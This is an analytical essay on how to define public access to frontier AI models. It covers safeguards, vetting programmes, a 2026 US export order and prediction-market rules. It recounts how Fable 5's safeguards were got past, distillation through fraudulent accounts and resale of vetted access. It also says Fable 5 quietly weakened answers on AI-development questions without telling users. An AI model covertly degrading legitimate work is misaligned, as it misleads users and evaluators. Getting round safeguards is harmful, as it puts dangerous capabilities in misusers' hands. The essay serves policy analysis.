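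Shortly after the launch, Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), eight other models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If so, the researchers got past the safeguards without gaining access to the capabilities that distinguish Mythos. Within about two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts routine coding more often.

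Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells the model and published the outside testers' results itself. Anthropic also says that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. In September the company reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. The UK institute, which had made the most progress against Fable 5, reportedly did not test Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to Kelly's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026). It was the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model.

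### Is a blocked capability public?

Even specialists use "public" inconsistently for these models. In its summary of the hacking tests, the UK AI Security Institute called GPT-5.5 the strongest "fully public model" it had tested, which implies that Mythos 5 was not fully public. A few lines later, it judged Mythos 5 better at attacking small networks than "any other publicly available model", although only vetted partners could use Mythos 5.

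Whether the public had access to the hacking skills that Fable 5 blocked at launch depends on the definition. The table applies four definitions to this case, then to versions of it with different circumstances.

| A capability is public if... | At launch | If Anthropic turns the safeguards off | If someone posts an easy universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| anyone can download weights that have it | No | No | No |
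| anyone can use a model whose weights have it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| users who simply ask for it get it | No | Yes | No |
| a skilled person can get it within a week | In part | Yes | Yes |

Under the first two definitions, the answer never changes, although either event would let far more people hack with Fable's help. The third definition accounts for the company's actions but not for attackers'. The fourth is the only one that accounts for both, but it is also the hardest to check, because a skilled person has to spend the week trying, and the result may be out of date after the next change to the classifiers.

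The main argument for counting a blocked capability as public is that the block may not last. The provider can change part of it without training a new model, as Anthropic did when it relaxed the biology safeguards. Someone could also steal the weights. In June, Anthropic estimated that a determined attempt by a sophisticated, well-funded state could have a significant chance of getting at Mythos 5's unblocked biology skills, although it didn't think such states were prioritising this.

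Anthropic's capability thresholds already work this way to some extent. A model crosses one of them if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known chemical or biological weapons. The company tests for this partly on a version of the model without refusal training. It treats Mythos 5 as having the capability and relies on safeguards and limits on access to keep the risk low. The threshold depends on what the model could do for such people, whether or not any of them can use it.

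However, calling a blocked capability public gives the provider no credit for the block. Fable 5 and a free download of the same weights would get the same label, so a company that cared only about the label would have no reason to build safeguards. The two releases also differ greatly in risk. In the invented example of the five barriers, turning off the safeguards raised the number of able people from 500 to 50,000. A provider can also repair a hosted model's safeguards after a jailbreak, as Anthropic did after Amazon's report, but it can't do this for weights people have already downloaded.

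Each argument is right for a different kind of threshold. A threshold that determines when a company must build safeguards should count blocked capabilities, because otherwise building the safeguards would remove the requirement to have them. A threshold meant to track how many people could misuse a model today should count only the capabilities people can reach by getting past the safeguards. This favours the fourth definition, ideally with the skill and time needed to get past them specified.

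Products built on an unblocked model are harder to classify. Claude Security scans a company's code for flaws and suggests repairs. It ran on Mythos 5.1 from September and now runs on Mythos 5.2. Every customer on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use it, though Anthropic vets organisations before giving them direct access to Mythos. These customers get some of Mythos's skill at finding flaws, but through a tool that offers little help with attacks. A definition based only on whether Mythos is public would miss this partial access, so it has to specify the task for which the model's capabilities are available.

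A block that users can't see is even harder to judge. At launch, Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened answers to questions about building advanced AI without notifying users. *Behold Mythos!* (2026), an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes developers' angry reaction and argues that customers should be free to use a product for any legitimate purpose, including competing with its maker. Anthropic quickly switched to a visible fallback. Before that, an outsider testing Fable on these questions could have wrongly concluded that the model lacked a skill.

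### Counting users instead

Some legal definitions are based on how many users a model has, regardless of what the model will do for them. Under the EU's AI Act, developers have extra duties if their general-purpose model has "systemic risk". Models above the Act's compute threshold are presumed to qualify, but the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on the criteria in Annex XIII. These include the model's size, training data, test results and reach. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market due to its reach once the developer has made it available to "at least 10 000 registered business users established in the Union". The annex also lists the number of registered end-users, but without a figure.

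Once a model passes 10,000 business users, it is presumed to meet the criterion on reach, but the Commission must still decide whether its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models before putting it in the systemic-risk category. If the Commission designates the model, the developer must test it, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

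Four invented models show what the count picks up:

| Model | Registered EU business users | Does the presumption apply? |
|---|---|---|
| A translation model with no dangerous skills | 12,000 | Yes |
| A hacking model for vetted security firms | 300 | No |
| A chatbot with 50 million private users | 2,000 | No |
| An open-weight model with a million anonymous downloads | Unknown | Unclear |

The AI Act doesn't define "registered business user", so it isn't clear whether the term covers a freelancer with a free account, or a company that reaches Fable through Amazon's or Google's cloud service. The EU's Digital Markets Act also uses a figure of 10,000 business users, but it counts businesses that were active during the year. The AI Act refers to businesses that the model has been made available to, so a firm that registered and never came back might still count.

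A user count is a reasonable measure of reach. If 12,000 businesses build on one model, a fault in it could affect all their customers at once, even if none of the businesses is malicious. The provider can take the number from its records, and the Commission can demand it.

For misuse, the count doesn't reflect who the users are or what they can get the model to do. Suppose one in ten million of a chatbot's 50 million private users is willing and able to misuse it, while one in 100 of the hacking model's 300 customers has an employee who would. That makes five people for the chatbot and at least three for the hacking model, even though the chatbot has more than 160,000 times as many users as the hacking model has customers. If the chatbot's provider turned off its safeguards, the number willing and able to misuse it might rise from five to 500 with no new users.

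## Identity and nationality checks

The provider of a hosted model can choose its customers and what the model will do for them. Vetted access means people get a capability only after the provider or a government has checked them. A definition of public access can therefore count a capability as public if anyone can get it without passing a check. But a "check" could mean anything from entering a phone number to proving that one's employer has permission to attack a power grid.

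### What each check establishes

| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Payment card | Someone can charge the card | Whose card it is |
| Phone number | Someone can receive a code at that number | Who they are, and how many other numbers they have |
| Government ID | A person matched the photo on an official document | Who uses the account afterwards |
| Institutional affiliation | The organisation exists and the applicant belongs to it | Whether the applicant is trustworthy |
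| Stated purpose | The applicant can describe an acceptable project | Whether the project is real |
| Nationality | The applicant's citizenship or right of residence | Where the model's answers go next |

Anthropic's ID check requires a physical document and may ask for a live selfie, according to the company's *Identity verification on Claude*. Anthropic does not accept photocopies, digital IDs or student cards. The check links an account to a person at the time of verification, but someone else could use the account later.

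An ID check doesn't necessarily establish nationality. Anthropic accepts driver's licences, which US states also issue to foreigners. A passport shows citizenship, but people with two passports can choose which one to present.

None of these checks establishes intent. A criminal can have a valid passport, a real job and a plausible project. Checking the passport still helps somewhat, because a provider that bans this person can recognise them if they apply again, and can give the police a name. The risk of being identified will deter some people but not others, especially if they don't expect anyone to trace the harm back to the model.

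Checks are more informative in combination. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* says that to get fewer restrictions on biology, an organisation must have a research purpose that fits its institutional mission. A software company that suddenly wants help with virology would stand out. A virology institute wouldn't, but someone inside it could still be malicious. OpenAI's terms therefore cover insider-risk controls, such as background checks where appropriate and a named person who oversees access, and require customers to report suspected misuse within 24 hours.

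### Vetted access in 2026

Project Glasswing began with about 50 organisations. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 more, based in over 15 countries, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The new group included power, water and healthcare organisations. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency reportedly got access too, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

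Anthropic chose partners whose code would cause a catastrophe if an attacker compromised it. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This criterion measures how badly an organisation needs the model but not how safe it is to give them access, so Anthropic also required each new partner to meet its security requirements first.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program takes applications. It used to offer one level of access, which covered only Opus and Sonnet models. Since October it has had three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.1 and its successor (Anthropic, *Cyber Verification Program*, 2026).

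| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Approved users | Target review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

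An individual applying for Defense Access needs a paid plan, a photo ID, a phone for the selfie and a description of their security work. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.2 on its product page as available to vetted organisations, but a freelance bug hunter can also apply under the programme's rules and might get access within two days.

Red Team Access requires evidence that is harder to fake. A penetration-testing firm needs, for example, a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without either can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, has two certified testers, and can show public information about its services and proof of recent work. Organisations must also attest to security measures such as background checks and company-controlled devices. Anthropic and the US government together review every application for Specialized Access.

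In biology, access is much narrower. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals a version of Mythos with safeguards designed for research. By September the company had enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, and at that point only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, whatever the purpose. Other biologists and chemists had to use the weaker Opus models, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*.

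OpenAI started its cybersecurity programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. In April it began expanding it to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them.

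The programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers. Individuals can apply only for the lower one, Daybreak Blue. According to OpenAI, they must be at least 18, pass an ID check, have an eligible paid plan and sign in with a physical security key, and the programme isn't available in every region. Blue reduces refusals on some models, such as GPT-6 Sol, but not on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI says reduced refusals on Astra require Daybreak Red, which is for organisations, and the specialised GPT-6 Cyber requires separate approval in addition to Red. Approved customers must also switch on the extra access themselves.

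If any check makes a capability non-public, Mythos-class hacking skill was non-public in April, when about 50 organisations had it, and still is now that individual researchers can apply online. The number of people who could misuse it has presumably risen a great deal since. The term "vetted" is therefore not very informative unless the definition also specifies the check, the work it permits and roughly how many people have passed it. Providers know all this, but outsiders depend on them to publish the numbers.

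### The export order of June 2026

Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered it not to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model without a licence. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the order in a letter, which arrived on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). He threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report on the letter.

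The Commerce Department uses "is informed" letters like this one to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for something. It has sent them fairly regularly to chip exporters about particular customers in China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

The order covered foreigners inside the US through the US rule on deemed exports. Under this rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the US counts as exporting it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, if a company in Seattle shows controlled source code to an Indian engineer in its office, the law treats this as an export to India. Foreign persons include everyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order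 also covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

It isn't clear that using a hosted model is an export. A Fable user receives answers but never sees the weights or source code, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, and the Bureau of Industry and Security said in 2016 that potential access to technology doesn't by itself count as releasing it. The bureau had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software isn't an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Congress was considering a bill to let the bureau regulate remote access, which suggests that some members thought the bureau couldn't already do so.

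The government's best argument is probably based on distillation, in which someone trains a new model on another model's answers. If enough questions can extract much of a model's ability, then letting people ask questions gradually gives them that ability. The Harvard essay disputes this argument by pointing out that export rules don't treat giving a foreign person in the US a compiled program as a deemed export of its source code, even though an engineer with enough time can partly reconstruct the source code from the program.

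### Why everyone lost access

Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers, including Americans. Its ID checks covered only a few situations, and hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable.

Checking every account holder's passport wouldn't have identified everyone using the models. Companies build models into sales platforms, coding tools and autonomous agents, which send requests on behalf of whoever is using them. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned companies to look for foreign employees and contractors who could use the models indirectly. Anthropic might know that a request came from a bank in Ohio without knowing that a Canadian contractor had typed it.

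Even a very accurate check would have left the company at legal risk. If 100 million foreign nationals tried to use a model and a check turned away 99% of them, one million would still get in, and each admission could be a violation. A company facing criminal penalties can be certain of complying only if it admits nobody or only people it already knows.

The order was about foreign nationals, but because it took effect immediately, it became a total ban in practice. With six months to prepare, Anthropic could perhaps have kept Fable running for Americans willing to show a passport.

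### Two accounts of the order

Anthropic believed that the government was reacting to the Amazon researchers' report on Fable's safeguards. According to the company, officials gave it only verbal evidence, and the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified recalling a model, no developer could release anything. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

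Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the government's decision before a House committee in July. He wouldn't confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. The decision "wasn't based on a phone call", he said, but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026). He also said the order hadn't gone through an interagency review and hadn't needed one.

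When members pressed Kessler on who had done the evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic says the same centre had praised Fable's safeguards, which is a little awkward for the government, though strong safeguards might still have been too weak for a model this capable.

### How the order ended

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of trusted partners without a licence, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, which names the partners in an annex. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that the exemption also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic.

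This is easier to explain by verification than by safeguards, since Mythos has fewer safeguards than Fable. Anyone can check whether an organisation is on a list, whereas Fable's users were numerous and mostly anonymous. By exempting the partners' foreign staff, the government also stopped asking about nationality inside those organisations and relied on the employers instead.

Lutnick withdrew the whole order on 30 June, citing the bureau's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that the department kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement.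 Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, while Mythos was still limited to a set of US organisations.

The main changes by then were a new safeguard, the classifier for Amazon's technique, and Anthropic's promises. Nobody had found a way to check nationality. The government's actual worry seems to have been that someone could get dangerous hacking help from Fable, and nationality was a poor proxy for that risk. The order cut off the Canadian staff of Legion LegalTech, a customer that sued over it, but its terms would have let an American ransomware gang keep using Fable.

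The episode may also have done lasting harm. In ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*, a manager at the software security firm Black Duck said that security leaders around the world had become wary of depending on models that could disappear from the market.

### Fake, shared and resold accounts

Anthropic already prohibited the use of Claude in China before the June order, but this didn't prevent large-scale use by Chinese companies. In February 2026 Anthropic announced that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they were using the answers to train their own models. The Hacker News (2026) reported the same figures.

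VPN Central's *Anthropic Exposes Chinese AI Labs' Claude Distillation Attacks with 16M+ Exchanges* attributes about 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and at least 150,000 to DeepSeek. It also reports that proxy services had resold access to get round the restrictions. None of the three companies had publicly answered Anthropic's accusation when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. OpenAI similarly told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security.

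Each fraudulent account averaged only about 670 exchanges, a number a busy programmer might also reach. That may partly explain the appeal of spreading the work over so many accounts. The total covers only what Anthropic detected. Getting 24,000 accounts past a passport and selfie check would presumably be much harder, so the figures are better evidence about ordinary sign-ups than about vetted access.

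Distillation also makes a leak from a hosted model harder to undo. A provider can close an account, but it can't retrieve the answers, and a company that has trained on them may publish its own model's weights. Anthropic warns that others can release distilled capabilities without adequate safeguards. A barred company with a few months of access could therefore give some of the capability to everyone.

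Vetted programmes can also fail. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process for Daybreak Blue and removed access from the affected individual accounts, whose owners had to apply again.

Both companies try to make approved accounts hard to pass on. OpenAI forbids customers from reselling or sharing access, and it requires individuals to use a security key whose secret nobody can copy to another device. Anthropic currently makes organisations with Defense Access replace API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December it will stop accepting long-lived keys. These measures work well against stolen passwords but do less to stop an approved user from willingly typing in someone else's questions.

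### A worked example

Suppose a million people apply to use a hacking model and 100 of them are malicious. A check wrongly rejects 5% of the honest applicants, or about 50,000 people. That is a serious drawback, but the check also stops 90% of the malicious applicants, which cuts the number of malicious users from 100 to ten.

Suppose one approved user sells access to the 90 malicious applicants the check rejected. All 100 malicious applicants can then use the model. The check still rejects 90% of malicious applicants, but its only effect is to keep out 50,000 honest people.

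About 950,000 people have passed the check. If each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of selling access, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999999<sup>950,000</sup>, or about 61%. With 10,000 approved users, it would be about 1%. Resale can therefore become more likely as a programme grows, even if the check and the people are as good as before.

Buyers who share a seller's account get less access than the seller had. If the account is limited to 900 requests a day, 90 people sharing it get ten each. The provider may also notice that one customer seems to be running 90 unrelated projects, and if it closes the account, all 90 people lose access.

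Rejected applicants can also try again, after seven days in Anthropic's case. If each attempt gave a malicious applicant an independent 10% chance of passing, about 52 of the 100 would pass within seven attempts, which would take six weeks. Real attempts aren't independent, because someone who fails with a forged passport will probably fail with it next time. But some applicants will learn what to fix, so the 90% figure for a single attempt overstates how many the check keeps out over repeated attempts.

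### Privacy, exclusion and power

Identity checks require people to hand over sensitive documents, and TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported concern about what AI companies might do with them. Anthropic says it uses the data only to confirm identity and meet legal and safety obligations, and never to train models. An outside firm, Persona, holds the ID images and selfies, although Anthropic can view the records, for instance to review an appeal. These assurances address the worry about training better than the worry about a breach, because a collection of passports is valuable to thieves whoever stores it. Limiting checks to the riskiest capabilities would at least keep the collection small, and people shouldn't have to submit a passport to plan a holiday with Fable.

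Checks also exclude legitimate users. A 17-year-old who finds security flaws can't join Daybreak, and an expert in an unsupported region can't either. An independent penetration tester can't get Anthropic's Red Team Access. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need advanced hacking tools to defend themselves, but Glasswing had about 200 members in June.

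One response is to give more people the results without giving them the model, as Claude Security does. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access poses the greatest danger because a malicious user can steer the model. The company now lets approved security firms use Mythos for clients, provided the clients receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. This helps defenders who need routine protection but does little for an independent researcher who wants to explore a new kind of attack.

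The objection that controlling access gives AI companies power is harder to answer. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A company that can give one bank a better defence than a rival bank has influence that software suppliers don't usually have, and it may be tempted to favour good customers.

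OpenAI says it doesn't want to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and prefers objective criteria, such as identity verification, which it hopes to automate. It also says that buying its products doesn't guarantee approval. Published criteria make favouritism easier to spot, but OpenAI still writes them and judges the applications. If someone fails verification, OpenAI's support staff can't overrule the decision or explain the checks behind it. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

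The US government already has a role in Anthropic's most sensitive programmes, and governments could take over some of these decisions. If the US government did so, the decisions would be more accountable to Americans, but not to a Canadian hospital or a Kenyan power company. June's order also showed that a government can decide as privately as a company. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee that questioned Kessler, complained that officials were making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply to everyone.

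## How forecasting questions define public release

Resolving a forecasting question means deciding whether the event happened. On the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi, people trade contracts that pay $1 if the answer is yes and nothing if it is no, so a price of 20 cents implies a probability of roughly 20%. Metaculus, a forecasting website, collects probabilities instead of bets.

Question writers have to define "public" before they know how the company will release its model. In prediction markets, an ambiguous word in the rules gives traders on each side a financial reason to insist on the reading that pays them. One Polymarket market on whether Anthropic would release a Mythos model by 9 June 2026 had reached $1.21 million in trading by 10 June.

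Kalshi's own staff apply its market rules, according to ClearMarket's *Will Anthropic release Mythos by 2025?* (2026), a page on a site that tracks market rules. On Polymarket, holders of a crypto token called UMA decide ambiguous cases, according to Orrery's *Next Mythos-Class Model released by September 9, 2026?*. Polymarket's main evidence is what the developer publishes, and Kalshi's standard contract also names the developer as its source. Relying on the developer makes most cases easy to decide, but it gives the company that sells the model a lot of influence over whether its release counts as public. Solflare's *When will Anthropic release Mythos?*, a trading page for the Kalshi market, mistakenly names OpenAI as the source that verifies the outcome.

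### Five wordings

Polymarket's *Claude Mythos released by…?* requires a model to be "launched and publicly accessible". An open beta (a trial version that anyone can join) counts, and so does an open rolling waitlist, where anyone can sign up and the company lets people in over time. A closed beta or "any form of private access" doesn't count. Anthropic must also announce that the general public can use the model, although a correctly labelled model on its website meets this requirement.

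Under the waitlist clause, a model could count as public from the start even if a million people signed up and the company admitted only 100 a week, so that the last of them waited about 192 years.

Kalshi's *MODELRELEASE*, a template for contracts about any AI company's models, requires a release "to the public". It excludes closed betas but includes a release to "only some paid members". Kalshi's rule for Mythos adds that a release through an expensive subscription tier counts. A $10,000-a-month plan would presumably qualify, as long as anyone could buy it.

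Kalshi used to define release more broadly. Its *CFTC Regulation 40.2(a) Notification* (2024), a filing with the US derivatives regulator, sets out a contract on the release of OpenAI's GPT-4.5. A beta or test version counted, and the terms didn't explicitly require a public release. A Mythos contract with the same terms might have paid out in April 2026, when the first partners got the preview.

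Metaculus questions have used two very different standards. *When will an AI model trained with the following orders of magnitude* asks when the general public will be able to download models trained with various multiples of GPT-4's compute. This requires open weights, so a model that is only hosted would not count. By contrast, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020) asks when such a system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* uses the same phrase for a lower standard of general AI. A company could meet the announcement requirement without letting any outsider use the system, which is reasonable for a question about when a capability first exists.

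The table shows how these wordings apply to six kinds of release, assuming that the company has announced the release and that the model meets the question's other conditions, such as those about its name or abilities.

| Who can use the model | Polymarket, Mythos | Kalshi, Mythos | Kalshi, GPT-4.5 | Metaculus, "downloadable" | Metaculus, "publicly announced" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited partners | No | No | Probably | No | Yes |
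| Verified applicants | Probably not | Probably not | Probably | No | Yes |
| People admitted from an open waitlist | Yes | Unclear | Probably | No | Yes |
| Anyone who buys an expensive subscription | Probably | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anyone, through a free hosted service | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anyone who downloads the weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Access limited to verified applicants, such as the security researchers who can now apply to use Mythos, is the hardest case to classify. Polymarket excludes private access, which probably rules this out, because Anthropic can reject applicants, whereas a waitlist only delays them. Kalshi's template is less clear, since approved researchers are arguably "some paid members". Hari (2026), in *Anthropic Mythos Release Date Odds*, reads the exception for paid tiers as covering plans that the public can buy, but not vetting programmes.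 That seems right, though a trader holding a Yes contract could dispute it.

The table leaves out leaked weights because the developer wouldn't have released them. If someone stole Mythos's weights and posted them online, anyone could download the model, but both Mythos markets should still resolve No. Of the five wordings, only "downloadable" clearly fits a leak. "Public" also doesn't specify where people must have access. If Anthropic had kept Fable available only to Americans in June, traders would have had to argue about whether access in one country counted as public.

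### How the Mythos markets resolved

A market also has to specify which model counts, and in 2026 this mattered more than how it worded the access requirement. Polymarket's market on the leaked model accepted any model named Claude Mythos, or any that Anthropic or credible reporting confirmed was the one in the March leak. Another Polymarket market accepted any model with "Mythos" in its name and any that Anthropic officially described as "Mythos-class". Kalshi accepted only "a model called Mythos".

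On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 only to vetted partners. Kalshi's contracts required a public release under the Mythos name, so neither model qualified. Kalshi settled its contract for a release before 15 June as No, and Hari reports that the contracts for July, August and September also settled as No.

By 10 June, the Polymarket price of a Mythos release by 9 June was 100%. According to the description of a follow-on market, which Orrery reproduces, Anthropic released "the Mythos-class model Claude Fable 5" on 9 June. The launch therefore counted as a public Mythos release on Polymarket but not on the other platform, although both accepted subscriptions and excluded closed betas.

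The test based on the leak is harder to apply to Fable 5. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, but Anthropic was already testing the model in the leak in March, and someone would have to decide whether that model was Mythos 5 or a predecessor of it.

The launch also lowered Kalshi's price for a public release of Mythos before 2027. The contract was trading at 89% on 3 June, according to ClearMarket, but by 12 August the last trade was at 17 cents, even though Anthropic had since given the public a model with the same weights as Mythos 5. The most likely explanation is that traders now expected the public version to keep the name Fable. These prices are rough, since little money had changed hands by 3 June. On that day, a release before November was trading at 94%, higher than a release before 2027, which makes no sense if the prices are probabilities.

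By September Kalshi also had a market on Anthropic's next Mythos-tier model, and its rules explicitly included models branded Fable. Anthropic announced Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, and the newer market paid out that afternoon. The older market stayed open, even though its sentence about public access was identical. Within an hour of the announcement, the older market's year-end contract traded as high as 39 cents and as low as 13. Hari attributes this to buyers reacting to the headline and sellers then reading the access clause.

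Hari also roughly calculates what the year-end contract was worth. If there was an 85% chance of another Mythos-tier launch before January, and a 25% chance that the public version would be called Mythos, the probability was 0.85 × 0.25, or about 21%. Most of the uncertainty was about the name. Anthropic launched another pair in November and again named the public version Fable.

### A release withdrawn after three days

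The June export order arrived three days after the launch, and the public couldn't use Fable 5 again until 1 July. Polymarket's contracts for a release by 15 June and by 30 June had already reached 100%. The model was unavailable on both dates, but Anthropic had released it by then.

Under Kalshi's template, a contract expires early once the release happens, and later revisions don't affect the result. If Kalshi had listed a contract on the public release of Fable 5 before 15 June, the contract would have paid out in full.

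A question about whether the public could use Fable 5 *on* 30 June would have resolved No, while the same question about 1 July would have resolved Yes. For open weights, asking whether a model was released *by* a date nearly always gives the same answer as asking whether it was available *on* that date, because copies survive whatever the developer does. Access to a hosted model can end, so a "released by" question can resolve Yes even if the public can no longer use the model.

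One fix would be to require 30 consecutive days of access. Fable 5 would then have met the test at the end of July instead of on 9 June. But this would not count shorter periods of access, even though three days is long enough for an attacker to use a model or for a rival to collect many of its answers.

Forecasting questions can also cover restrictions on access. Metaculus' *Will the US restrict access to some APIs to generative AI* (2024) asks whether the US will do so before 2030. The June order seems to qualify, but it lasted only 18 days, so the answer could depend on whether a temporary restriction counts.

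### Does a clean question track misuse?

These market rules are fairly easy to check, but they don't reliably reflect changes in who could misuse a model. If Anthropic turned off all of Fable's safeguards, far more people could use it to break into networks, but prices in the Mythos markets wouldn't move, except perhaps through speculation about what Anthropic might do next.

A market's outcome can also depend on a model's name. If Anthropic renamed Fable "Mythos Lite" and changed nothing else, Kalshi's older market should resolve Yes, even though the same people could do the same things with the model.

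These definitions suit the platforms' traders, who mostly want to know when a product will ship, because a product's name and sign-up page are good evidence of that. But the prices can mislead someone who treats them as a measure of danger. A hospital worried about hacking could have seen 100% on Polymarket in June and concluded that Mythos-level attacks were now available to all, when Fable was passing most requests for such attacks to a weaker model. Kalshi's 17% in August could have misled the same hospital in the other direction, by suggesting that the public was unlikely to get anything like Mythos soon.

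A forecasting question could track the potential for misuse more closely by specifying a tester, a task and a time limit. One example is whether the UK AI Security Institute will report by a certain date that its staff completed a simulated network attack within five working days, using only a model that anyone can subscribe to. The answer would depend on the safeguards as well as the model, and anyone could check it by reading the report. But the answer could also be No because the institute hadn't run the test or hadn't published the result. This is a practical problem, since the institute was reportedly excluded from the tests before Mythos 5.1's release.

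### Forecasts of harm

Forecasters can also estimate the harm directly, making their estimates conditional on stated assumptions about access. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study of whether large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, might enable the use of biological weapons. The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, most of them with doctorates, and 22 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments).

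Participants estimated the risk that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They estimated it again under 13 scenarios about what AI could do, and under others in which governments and companies took precautions. The table shows the experts' median answers for four cases.

| Assumption | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
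| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on models and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes two precautions. The most advanced models must be proprietary, with closed weights and safeguards against jailbreaks, and major economies must require companies that sell made-to-order DNA and RNA to screen both customers and orders. Together, these precautions remove about nine-tenths of the increase in risk from 0.3% to 1.25%.

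The requirement for closed weights is easy to miss. The study's headline finding mentions only anti-jailbreaking measures and screening, and the abstract of the full paper, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, refers to "LLM safeguards". A reader could mistake the 0.4% for a forecast about a world with open-weight models that refuse dangerous requests. That would be a much weaker precaution than the one the experts considered, because people can strip refusals from open weights.

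The 0.4% figure also applies to both precautions together, so it doesn't show how much of the reduction comes from restricting access to models. Screening DNA orders could stop some people who have an unrestricted model, because they would still need the materials.

The condition about the virology test specifies a model's score but not who can access the model, so a model locked in a laboratory could meet it as well as one that is free to download. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 had reached this level by April 2025, although most participants had expected it after 2030. This finding doesn't establish that the risk is now 1.5%, because an expert who imagined an open-weight model with this score would have been estimating a different risk from an expert who imagined a well-guarded hosted one.

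The influenza condition is closer to an access definition, because it specifies how many people AI has enabled to do something. But it is hard to reconcile with the precautions. If safeguards stop most non-experts from getting a model's help, the model hasn't enabled half of them. The two are compatible only if "enabled" means non-experts could do it with an unrestricted model.

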